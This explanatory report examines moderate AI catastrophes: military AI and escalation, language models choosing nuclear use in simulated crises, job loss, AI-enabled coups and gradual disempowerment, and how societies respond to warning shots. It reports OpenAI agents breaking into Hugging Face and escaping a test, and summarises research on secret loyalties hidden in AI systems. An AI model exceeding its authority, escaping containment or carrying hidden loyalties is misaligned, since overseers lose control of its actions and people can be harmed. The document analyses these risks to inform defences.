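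Reusable respirators last for years, so a government can stockpile them for hospital staff and for the people who run power and water supplies. Better ventilation for every school has to be installed before an outbreak begins. ASHRAE, an association of building engineers, published a standard in 2023 for how much clean air a building should supply when infection risk is high. The standard is voluntary unless a law or building code adopts it. Cleaner air would also reduce colds and flu every winter, so the investment could be worthwhile even if nobody releases an engineered disease.

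### How AI could make a war more likely

Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes how armies use AI to recognise objects in drone footage, analyse intelligence and assess threats. The speed of these tools is dangerous because when one side can find and attack targets in minutes, the other has less time to decide whether to move its forces, fire or wait. Each government may then want faster tools because its rival has them.

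Suppose two countries have warships in a disputed strait. One country's AI system detects the other's missile launchers leaving their base for an exercise and wrongly concludes that an attack is likely. On its advice, commanders spread out their own launchers to protect them. The other country's system detects this movement and also concludes that an attack is likely. Analysts once needed hours to make such an assessment, and in that time somebody might have telephoned the other side. With AI, both leaders have a confident assessment within minutes, along with a warning that they could lose their missiles if they delay.

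In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. But he concedes that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The strait example is plausible, but no war is known to have started that way.

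AI could also make war less likely. Better analysis might show that missile launchers were taking part in an exercise rather than preparing an attack, and getting intelligence three hours sooner would give military staff three more hours to think. Whether they use that time depends on how much their leaders fear an immediate attack. Faster analysis is therefore safer for a country whose forces can survive a first strike, because it can wait before responding.

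People need independent grounds for judging a warning if they are to catch false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was an error, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. A modern officer might see an assessment that already combines data from satellites, radar and intercepted messages, and have nothing else to compare it with.

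Armies and their opponents are increasingly using commercial AI models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for national security work. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the operator. In July 2026 University of Cambridge researchers reported that Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group active in Nigeria, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. According to the Irish Times' account of the research, the uses included combat operations, the design of explosive devices and propaganda.

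These cases show that AI is already part of warfare. They provide much less evidence about whether it makes leaders more willing to escalate, because governments keep those discussions secret.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by having language models play war games. In *Human vs. machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then ran the same crisis with language models in place of the players. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the details of the set-up. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, which is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to predict how a particular adversary will behave.

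*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models escalated to nuclear use despite the nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons that many scholars credit with preventing their use since 1945. All-out strategic attacks were rare but did occur. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflicts sped up when both sides' threats were credible, the opposite of what deterrence is meant to achieve. Some models reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew.

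These results should not be read as odds of nuclear war. Choices in a simulation have no real consequences, and a model may make the dramatic choice because stories about nuclear crises tend to go that way. Human players also know that a war game isn't real, so a comparison with people in the same game, like Lamparth and colleagues', is more informative than the models' choices alone. A game that opens with a nuclear crisis also can't show whether a model would have helped to avoid it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is broader, since it also includes scenarios about arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

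The experiments also give models more authority than any government is known to have given them. In practice, a model would more likely write a list of options for an officer, who could ignore it. But if the list never includes surrender or withdrawal, the officer may give them less thought, especially with ten minutes to decide. Before buying a system, armed forces could test whether it offers a way to back down in many different crises. They should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

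### Human control and the US-China talks

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is important, but it covers only the final decision. A president who personally ordered a nuclear strike because of an AI system's mistaken warning would still have complied with it.

Other nuclear restraints are weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace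 declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi also discussed military AI that day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This would go well beyond the agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying only that AI must remain under human control, and does not mention the military.

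TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Even confirming every strike may provide little oversight. If a system proposes 500 targets a day and three officers each spend ten hours reviewing them, they have less than four minutes per target. A useful rule would therefore have to cover how much time and information officers get, as well as whether they are present.

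Similar difficulties have held up limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but states don't seem to have agreed on one. Verification would be hard because a software update can make a remote-controlled drone autonomous. Governments might find it easier to start by banning only autonomous attacks on nuclear forces and their command systems, where a mistake would be most dangerous and even rivals have an interest in restraint.

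The most practical result of the US-China talks so far is a plan for a hotline. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good. Neither side seems to have published rules for the channel or a timetable for opening it.

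Those rules are important. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement will define an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche notes that if AI agents from one country broke into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government would show that the attack wasn't deliberate.

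The Hugging Face attack makes LaRoche's problem look even harder. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, American officials might have spent that time sincerely denying any involvement, and their next assurance would have been less believable once they were found to be wrong. A hotline for AI incidents therefore needs a second link, from companies to their governments, and companies need to be required to report escaped agents within hours.

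Officials also have to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular rehearsals would build that habit without a treaty. This matters because an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times. Officials could begin by rehearsing an attack like the one on Hugging Face, with the victim in one country and the developer in the other.

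## Job loss, concentrated power and harms that add up

AI could do great harm through decisions that nobody would report as an incident. A law firm might stop hiring trainees, a welfare ministry might replace its caseworkers with AI, and an army might buy drones that need fewer soldiers. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but thousands of them together could leave millions of people without an income, or leave a government with little reason to care what its citizens want.

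Slow harm is also harder to reverse in time, because a society could lose the means of undoing it before most people notice that they need them. After a sudden harm such as a blackout, by contrast, engineers know when they have restored the power.

### When jobs disappear faster than people can move

Jobs disappear all the time, and most people who lose one find another. But AI could eliminate jobs faster than people find new ones, so the number of people out of work would grow every year. People without work would spend less, which would hurt other businesses. The government would collect less tax just as more people claimed benefits, so it would have to borrow, raise taxes or cut services, and voters would look for someone to blame.

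The speed of the change matters at least as much as the number of jobs AI can do. The table uses invented numbers for the United States, starting with a workforce of about 170 million and 4% unemployment.

| Jobs AI eliminates each year | Displaced workers who find new jobs each year | Extra unemployed after five years | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4 million | 5 million | 7% |
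| 5 million | 2 million | 15 million | 13% |
| 10 million | 3 million | 35 million | 25% |

The unemployment rate in the last row matches that of 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. In that row, AI would have eliminated 50 million jobs in five years. If the same losses took 25 years, only 2 million people a year would need new work, and the economy in that row could absorb all of them.

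New jobs might absorb fewer displaced workers than in the past. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the new jobs that growth creates. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, which would speed up the replacement.

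AI could reduce tax revenue by shifting income from wages to profits, but the overall effect on public finances is uncertain. Wages make up about 60% of US output. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15% (both rates are invented). It collects $24 from every $100 of income. If the share of wages falls to 40%, it collects $21, an eighth less. Output would have to grow by about 14% to make up the difference, and by more if the unemployed need support. AI capable of replacing a third of all paid work might well bring that much growth. Whether there is a fiscal crisis therefore depends on how soon the growth arrives and whether governments can tax profits, which companies can move abroad more easily than workers can move.

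### What the jobs data show

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the companies in the sample grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that language models could take on.

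Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other 60%. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and older workers show no comparable gap. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI has destroyed a fifth of entry-level work.

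Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. That explanation fits the finding that losses are greatest where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it as an assistant. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But some of the trends began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data.

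Studies elsewhere disagree as well. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. That timing counts against AI as the cause, because ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and ruled out any average effect on earnings or hours larger than about 1%.

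Graduate unemployment could also stay flat while exposed jobs disappear. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works for a hospital isn't unemployed, and growth in less exposed jobs suggests that many young people have made similar moves. If so, the economy is still absorbing the people AI displaces, as in the first row of the table.

How companies have made the change is more worrying than its size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that they mostly hired fewer young people and seldom dismissed existing staff. There are no mass layoffs to report, and the people affected may never learn that a job would have existed. Companies that train few beginners now will have fewer experienced workers in ten years, including people who can check AI output.

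### What size of shock would be a catastrophe

A decade of poor job prospects for graduates would not be a moderate catastrophe, and even very high unemployment in one country may not be one. Greek unemployment passed 27% in 2013, after the economy had shrunk by about a quarter. Greece suffered badly, but it remained a democracy and had no war or famine.

Research on layoffs gives a rough idea of the harm to health. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter's *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) studied experienced men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rates stayed high, and a man who lost his job at 40 lost an estimated 1 to 1.5 years of life. If the 35 million extra unemployed people in the table each lost as much, they would lose 35 to 52 million years of life in total, about as many as if a million people died at 40. This total is probably too high,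 since younger people recover more easily and good income support should help, but it covers only one country. Unemployment on that scale in several large economies, lasting for years and with little support, could do as much harm as the disasters that kill a few million people.

The political effects could be worse. In Germany the Nazi party went from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, as unemployment rose to about six million. Economic collapse gives people who want to end democracy a much larger audience, though they don't always succeed. Britain and the United States also had mass unemployment and stayed democratic.

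### When rulers need fewer people

Chapman thinks the power AI confers is more important than how intelligent it is. In his view, AI is dangerous when it creates large, unchecked pools of power, whether people or AI systems end up using them.

Rulers' power is limited by their dependence on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. If a coup needs 300 officers and officials, each 99% likely to obey, the chance that all of them obey is about 5%. If machines replace all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 82%. Real coups can survive some refusals, and people often decide together, but the example shows why replacing even loyal staff could make a coup easier.

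Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three main ways that AI could help a small group take over a country, including an established democracy:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that appear to obey the law. If those systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
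- A few people at an AI company or in a government could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design.

The first needs a leader who already controls the army or civil service. The second could also work for a company executive or a foreign government, and it would be hard to detect before the coup began.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens could lose influence over the state more slowly, without anyone plotting to take it from them. States depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law as officials and judges. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, a government loses less by neglecting schools or ignoring protests. If machines do the policing, it has less reason to fear that officers will side with protesters. They compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, which are often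 less responsive to their people.

Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Retired people are another, because they do little paid work but still have great influence in most democracies through their votes. Established institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped to create them. But no country has tested democracy without relying on its citizens' work at all. Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army and courts, and pensioners have working relatives who expect to retire one day.

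Rulers would also take a considerable risk by relying on machines. OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test in July 2026, and a dictator's AI police might be no more obedient. Drones need mechanics, fuel and spare parts. For now, these are real obstacles to a coup carried out mainly by machines, but they offer less protection against a government that uses AI to find its critics and ordinary police to arrest them.

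### From many small harms to a permanent one

An AI-assisted dictatorship could be one of history's worst oppressions and still end. Two arguments suggest that slow harms might instead become permanent.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, with accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

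In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has made people afraid to dissent. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

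A simple model shows what this argument depends on. Let h be the new damage each year and r the share of existing damage that society repairs:

damage next year = (1 − r) × damage this year + h

If h is 2 and society repairs 20% of the damage a year, the damage levels off at 10, however long the harm continues. If society repairs only 5%, it levels off at 40. If collapse happens at 30, only the second society collapses, though both suffer the same harm each year. Small harms therefore don't have to add up to a disaster, but they do if they also weaken courts, journalism, public finances or whatever else makes repairs possible, as Kasirzadeh believes they would.

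She is less convincing on why the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections helped with the recovery. Researchers in several countries had vaccines within a year, and the world economy began growing again in 2021. Her scenario is a plausible route to a moderate catastrophe, and she allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis in which the result is catastrophic but not existential.

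Kulveit and colleagues have a better explanation for permanence, because in their account nothing has to collapse. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
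4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies pay for political influence.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to feed themselves.

People could lose economic and political influence even if every AI system does what it is told. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that refuses to automate its army falls behind a rival that automates its own. Many people might grow richer for a time while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

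### Would people put up with it?

The main objection is that societies usually correct harms they can see. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes things worse and for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People would probably resist, as they have before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, as farm labourers did in the 1830s. Screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

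He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. European countries have stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. If one country automated its government disastrously, others could learn from it.

But the machine-breakers lost. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and British wages lagged behind output for several decades before catching up. Much of the later improvement came through unions and the vote, and unions had power because factories needed workers. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace everyone with software. So this history supports Jedlička only as long as people's work remains valuable, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lose its value.

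Resistance makes permanent disempowerment less likely, but it could make a moderate catastrophe, such as a civil war, more likely. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people who make their living from AI and people it has impoverished, and he thinks such conflicts could begin before AI can do what people fear. The political reaction to layoffs may depend more on what the public believes caused them than on what actually did.

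A LessWrong commenter accepts most of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* but thinks the pressures it describes are more likely to give power to a few humans, or to AI systems with bad goals, than to disempower everyone. This seems right, at least for the early stages, because the people who own the AI companies and command the armies have strong reasons to keep control.

If ownership is the problem, one answer is to give everyone a share in AI companies or a loyal AI system to represent their interests. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal representatives might not solve problems that require people to act together. For example, each company's AI could correctly advise replacing staff before competitors do, though most owners would prefer that no company did. The owners would need a binding rule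 for all companies and a government willing to enforce it.

### What separates a setback from lock-in

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests assessing a collapse of civilisation by asking which functions society has lost, how badly, and what would count as restoring them. It proposes no universal threshold. A collapse is irreversible only if the conditions needed to restore those functions are permanently lost.

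In the 2010s, Australia automated welfare decisions through a scheme known as Robodebt, which used simple software to demand repayments from people on benefits, often wrongly. Victims, journalists and lawyers fought it for years. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million, and a royal commission later investigated. People recovered from this harm because they could discover the error and challenge it in an independent court, and because the government obeyed the law.

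*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how that process could fail. Individual appeals can't correct a flaw that affects every decision, officials treat criticism as a threat to their authority, and citizens gradually give up. Returning to human decisions may also be expensive. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) formally models a government that standardises and automates its administration under temporary pressure. A later democratic government removes part of the system, but stops once further repairs cost more than they seem to be worth. The country is then more vulnerable to abuse by insiders than if it had built the system in calmer times.

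Loss of skills can prolong the damage too. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that hands a skill to AI for ten years needs centuries of practice to regain it. That is hard to believe of skills that survive in textbooks or in other countries, but a milder version is plausible. If a ministry dismisses its caseworkers and shreds their manuals, it might need several years to train replacements, and would have to keep using the faulty software in the meantime.

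All of this describes very slow recovery. For lock-in, something would also have to prevent the usual ways bad governments end. Dictators die and their heirs quarrel, their supporters desert them, or another country defeats them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how AI could weaken each of these threats. Automated armies and bureaucracies let a leader rely on fewer supporters, and AI supporters could stay loyal to a regime's values permanently. If a single government ruled the world, there would be no rival state to defeat it.

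The same family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through two successions, with human guards and informers. The oppression has been permanent for people who have spent their whole lives there, but humanity can still recover from it because other countries remain free and the regime can lose the loyalty of the people it depends on. A locked-in world would need obedient machines, no outside rivals and no way for its subjects to organise, all at once. That makes it less likely than an ordinary dictatorship, though Kulveit and colleagues would say that competition pushes every country in the same direction.

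### How to keep slow harms reversible

Income support has to reach people whom conventional unemployment insurance misses. In most American states, that insurance lasts no more than 26 weeks, which suits a short recession. It also usually requires a work history, so it doesn't help a 22-year-old who can't find a first job. Cash payments with no time limit or required work history would cover both the long-term unemployed and people who have never had a job. In an American trial reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024), 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours less a week than a comparison group, so most of them did not give up work. The trial can't show what would happen if jobs were scarce.

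Paying $1,000 a month to all 35 million extra unemployed people in the table would cost $420 billion a year, a little over 1% of US output. Politics is a bigger obstacle than money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on revenue from AI, but they warn that people who depend on the state for their income lose influence over it. Payments that legislators can cut each year would be weak protection. Alaska has paid residents part of its oil wealth since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money. Giving people shares to own outright would make them less dependent on the state, as long as they didn't have to sell the shares in an emergency.

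Retraining works best when it leads to particular jobs. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of courses designed with employers in growing industries and found earnings gains of 14 to 39% after training. However, these courses screen their applicants, and AI might take over the new occupation too. Since companies have mainly cut back on hiring beginners, governments could instead subsidise trainee posts. This would help young people now and preserve skills that organisations will need if their AI systems fail. *The enrichment paradox* similarly recommends that existing staff regularly practise working without AI.

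Limits on government use of AI matter most where officials can take away someone's freedom or income. A law could require a named person to approve each arrest or loss of benefits, give that person enough time to review the case, and guarantee an appeal to someone with the power to change the whole system. It could also make contracts for automated systems expire unless the legislature renews them, which would force governments to reconsider decisions they made under pressure. The most important uses are currently exempt from such rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity.

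Companies need limits too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting how far AI systems can own assets or take part in markets. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without the rule will gain an advantage. A stopgap is still useful if it lasts until people find out which uses of AI are harmful.

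Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even when the order comes from a head of state or the chief executive of the company that built them. Outside auditors would check a system for secret loyalties before an army or ministry used it. No existing test can reliably find a well-hidden loyalty, so auditors would also need to inspect the training data and the records of who changed the model. Governments could buy from several suppliers so that one corrupted model couldn't control all their forces. They could also give courts and legislatures AI tools that the executive branch doesn't run.

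Dispersing control by letting anyone download a model prevents a single company or ruler from monopolising it, but it also gives criminals a tool for attacking hospitals, and nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore favour sharing the most powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another, rather than releasing them to everyone. That would remove much of the danger from a single ruler or company, as long as the institutions stay independent.

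## Early warning signs and how societies respond to them

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger disaster believable to people who could act to prevent it. Some people who worry about AI have long expected a warning shot to lead to strict rules, because politicians would take the danger seriously after seeing a small version of it. The best test of that idea so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Politicians reacted within days, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

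### Capability, near misses and harm

The earliest warning is usually a test showing that a model could do something dangerous, before anyone has used it that way. Such results leave the most time to act, but they are easy to dismiss because high scores may not translate into real abilities. In the laboratory trial with beginners, for example, access to the leading models made little measurable difference.

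A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It is better evidence than a test score, but people can read it as a warning or as reassurance. Engineers found damaged rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters after several flights. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this growing acceptance the normalisation of deviance.

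Actual harm is the hardest warning sign to dismiss, but it appears only after somebody has suffered. With a contagious disease, the first cases may also come too late to prevent a catastrophe. The breach of Hugging Face harmed one company and was a near miss for the many developers who download models from that company.

A good sign is something that people can observe before a catastrophe and that could turn out either way. These are some candidates for the routes to harm described so far:

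| Route | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds and persuasion | hostility between parties keeps growing the longer people use a ranked feed | opinions that AI has changed return to normal within weeks |
| Cyberattacks | attackers using AI reach the control systems of several utilities | small utilities install urgent fixes much faster |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | developers take longer to notice unauthorised behaviour in each new model | outside investigators find few incidents that developers missed |
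| Engineered disease | in a large trial, beginners with AI complete the laboratory work far more often than those without | DNA suppliers refuse nearly all disguised test orders for dangerous sequences |
| War | armies give officers less time to check AI warnings | American and Chinese officials answer each other's calls in rehearsals |
| Job loss | people who lose their jobs take longer each year to find new ones | hiring of young workers recovers in jobs exposed to AI |
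| Concentrated power | a leader replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that only the leader controls | courts overturn automated decisions and the government complies |

Statistical agencies already collect much of the data on jobs, but most other warning signs are harder to see. Only AI developers know how long they take to notice unauthorised behaviour by their systems, and armies rarely publish how they use AI. Governments could begin by paying for measurements that nobody has a commercial reason to make, such as how quickly small utilities install software fixes.

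### Why a clear sign may lead nowhere

In 2026, a group of researchers proposed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. They already favour an immediate halt to building more capable general AI, and they want to persuade others not to wait for a disaster. The table applies their conditions to two events that people often expect to serve as warnings.

| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
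|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | plausible, though laboratory work is a barrier | more likely, since attackers already use AI |
| Timely enough to act on | doubtful, because the emergency could overwhelm governments | probably |
| Visceral, so that people feel it | yes | yes, if essential services stop |
| Sudden | yes | yes, though a long series of attacks could come to seem normal |
| Unexpected | yes, for most people | doubtful after years of warnings |
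| Attributable to AI | doubtful | more likely |
| Producing a backlash against AI development | doubtful, because AI would help to develop vaccines | doubtful, because people may want AI for defence |
| Response available | partly, such as DNA screening and cleaner air | partly, such as separate networks and manual operation |

Attribution is the biggest difference between the two. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Even if investigators traced a new disease to a laboratory, they would have to show that AI had helped make it. The evidence might be spread across several accounts, or the AI company might have deleted it. A model running on the attacker's own computer might leave no records.

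Attacks on infrastructure often leave better evidence, such as commands that arrive faster than a person could type them, but investigators need time to find it. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear from early accounts whether the attackers had used AI. If an AI agent caused a week-long blackout, people might blame a storm or a foreign government for days before anyone mentioned AI.

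How much the public notices an attack depends more on how far it disrupts daily life than on how much skill it took. In 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol across the region. The hack that cut Ukraine's power in 2015 was much more difficult, yet few people outside the security industry remember it.

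If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight would be 17%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the conditions tend to go together and governments sometimes act when one is missing.

The backlash condition also reflects what the researchers want. They count it as a failure if a disaster leads to better defences while AI development continues, because they think superintelligence would still kill everyone. For moderate catastrophes, better defences are a success. If an attack on one water company led others to separate their control systems from the internet, it would be a useful warning even if nobody became more hostile to AI.

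Even so, the researchers are right that severe harm doesn't guarantee better defences. COVID-19 was visceral, sudden and, to most people, unexpected, yet few governments have since improved the air in public buildings or built up large stocks of reusable respirators.

People get used to slow harms. *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change* (Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues, 2025) found that people perceived a greater impact from climate change when they were shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they were shown the same warming as a temperature graph. AI developers and statistical agencies could use the same approach, for example by reporting each quarter whether any agent left its test environment, which is easier to understand than a score that rises by a few points a year.

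### What earlier disasters led to

Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some security experts thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". In March 1979 a reactor at that Pennsylvania plant partly melted after its cooling system failed. It released very little radiation and killed nobody immediately, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and power companies cancelled many planned reactors. The comparison is still less encouraging than it sounds, because other governments studied the accident but signed no treaty, as the damage had stayed within the United States.

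The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government acknowledged it only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted two treaties. One requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and the other organises emergency assistance. Governments could act this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had experts who could draft the treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

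These treaties were also fairly easy to accept, because neither set safety standards for reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does deal with reactor safety, was not adopted until 1994. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Germany, however, decided to close all its reactors.

A measurement was enough to prompt governments to act on ozone depletion. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Industry resisted regulation for about a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then, diplomats had a framework for negotiation, and the manufacturer DuPont could expect to profit from substitutes.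 Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting chemicals compared with 1990.

COVID-19 did far more damage but led to a weaker agreement. Negotiators took more than three years to produce the pandemic treaty that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, does not include the United States, and left the rules on sharing pathogen samples unresolved.

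A comparison of such cases suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

| Event | Institution ready | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Politics aligned | Solution ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | yes | yes | no | no | mostly domestic | no treaty |
| Chernobyl | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | two treaties within five months |
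| Fukushima | yes | yes | limited | no | partly | non-binding plan |
| Ozone hole | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Montreal Protocol after two years |
| COVID-19 | yes | disputed | yes | no | partly | weak treaty after several years |

Five events are too few to show which conditions matter. Both clear successes met all five conditions, so a government that could arrange only three can't tell which three to choose. "Politics aligned" is especially hard to judge before the outcome, since the best evidence that governments were willing to agree is that they did. Countries also agreed to treaties on Antarctica and outer space without a disaster first. And people remember these events partly because they were unusually severe or successful, so the list leaves out many forgotten warnings.

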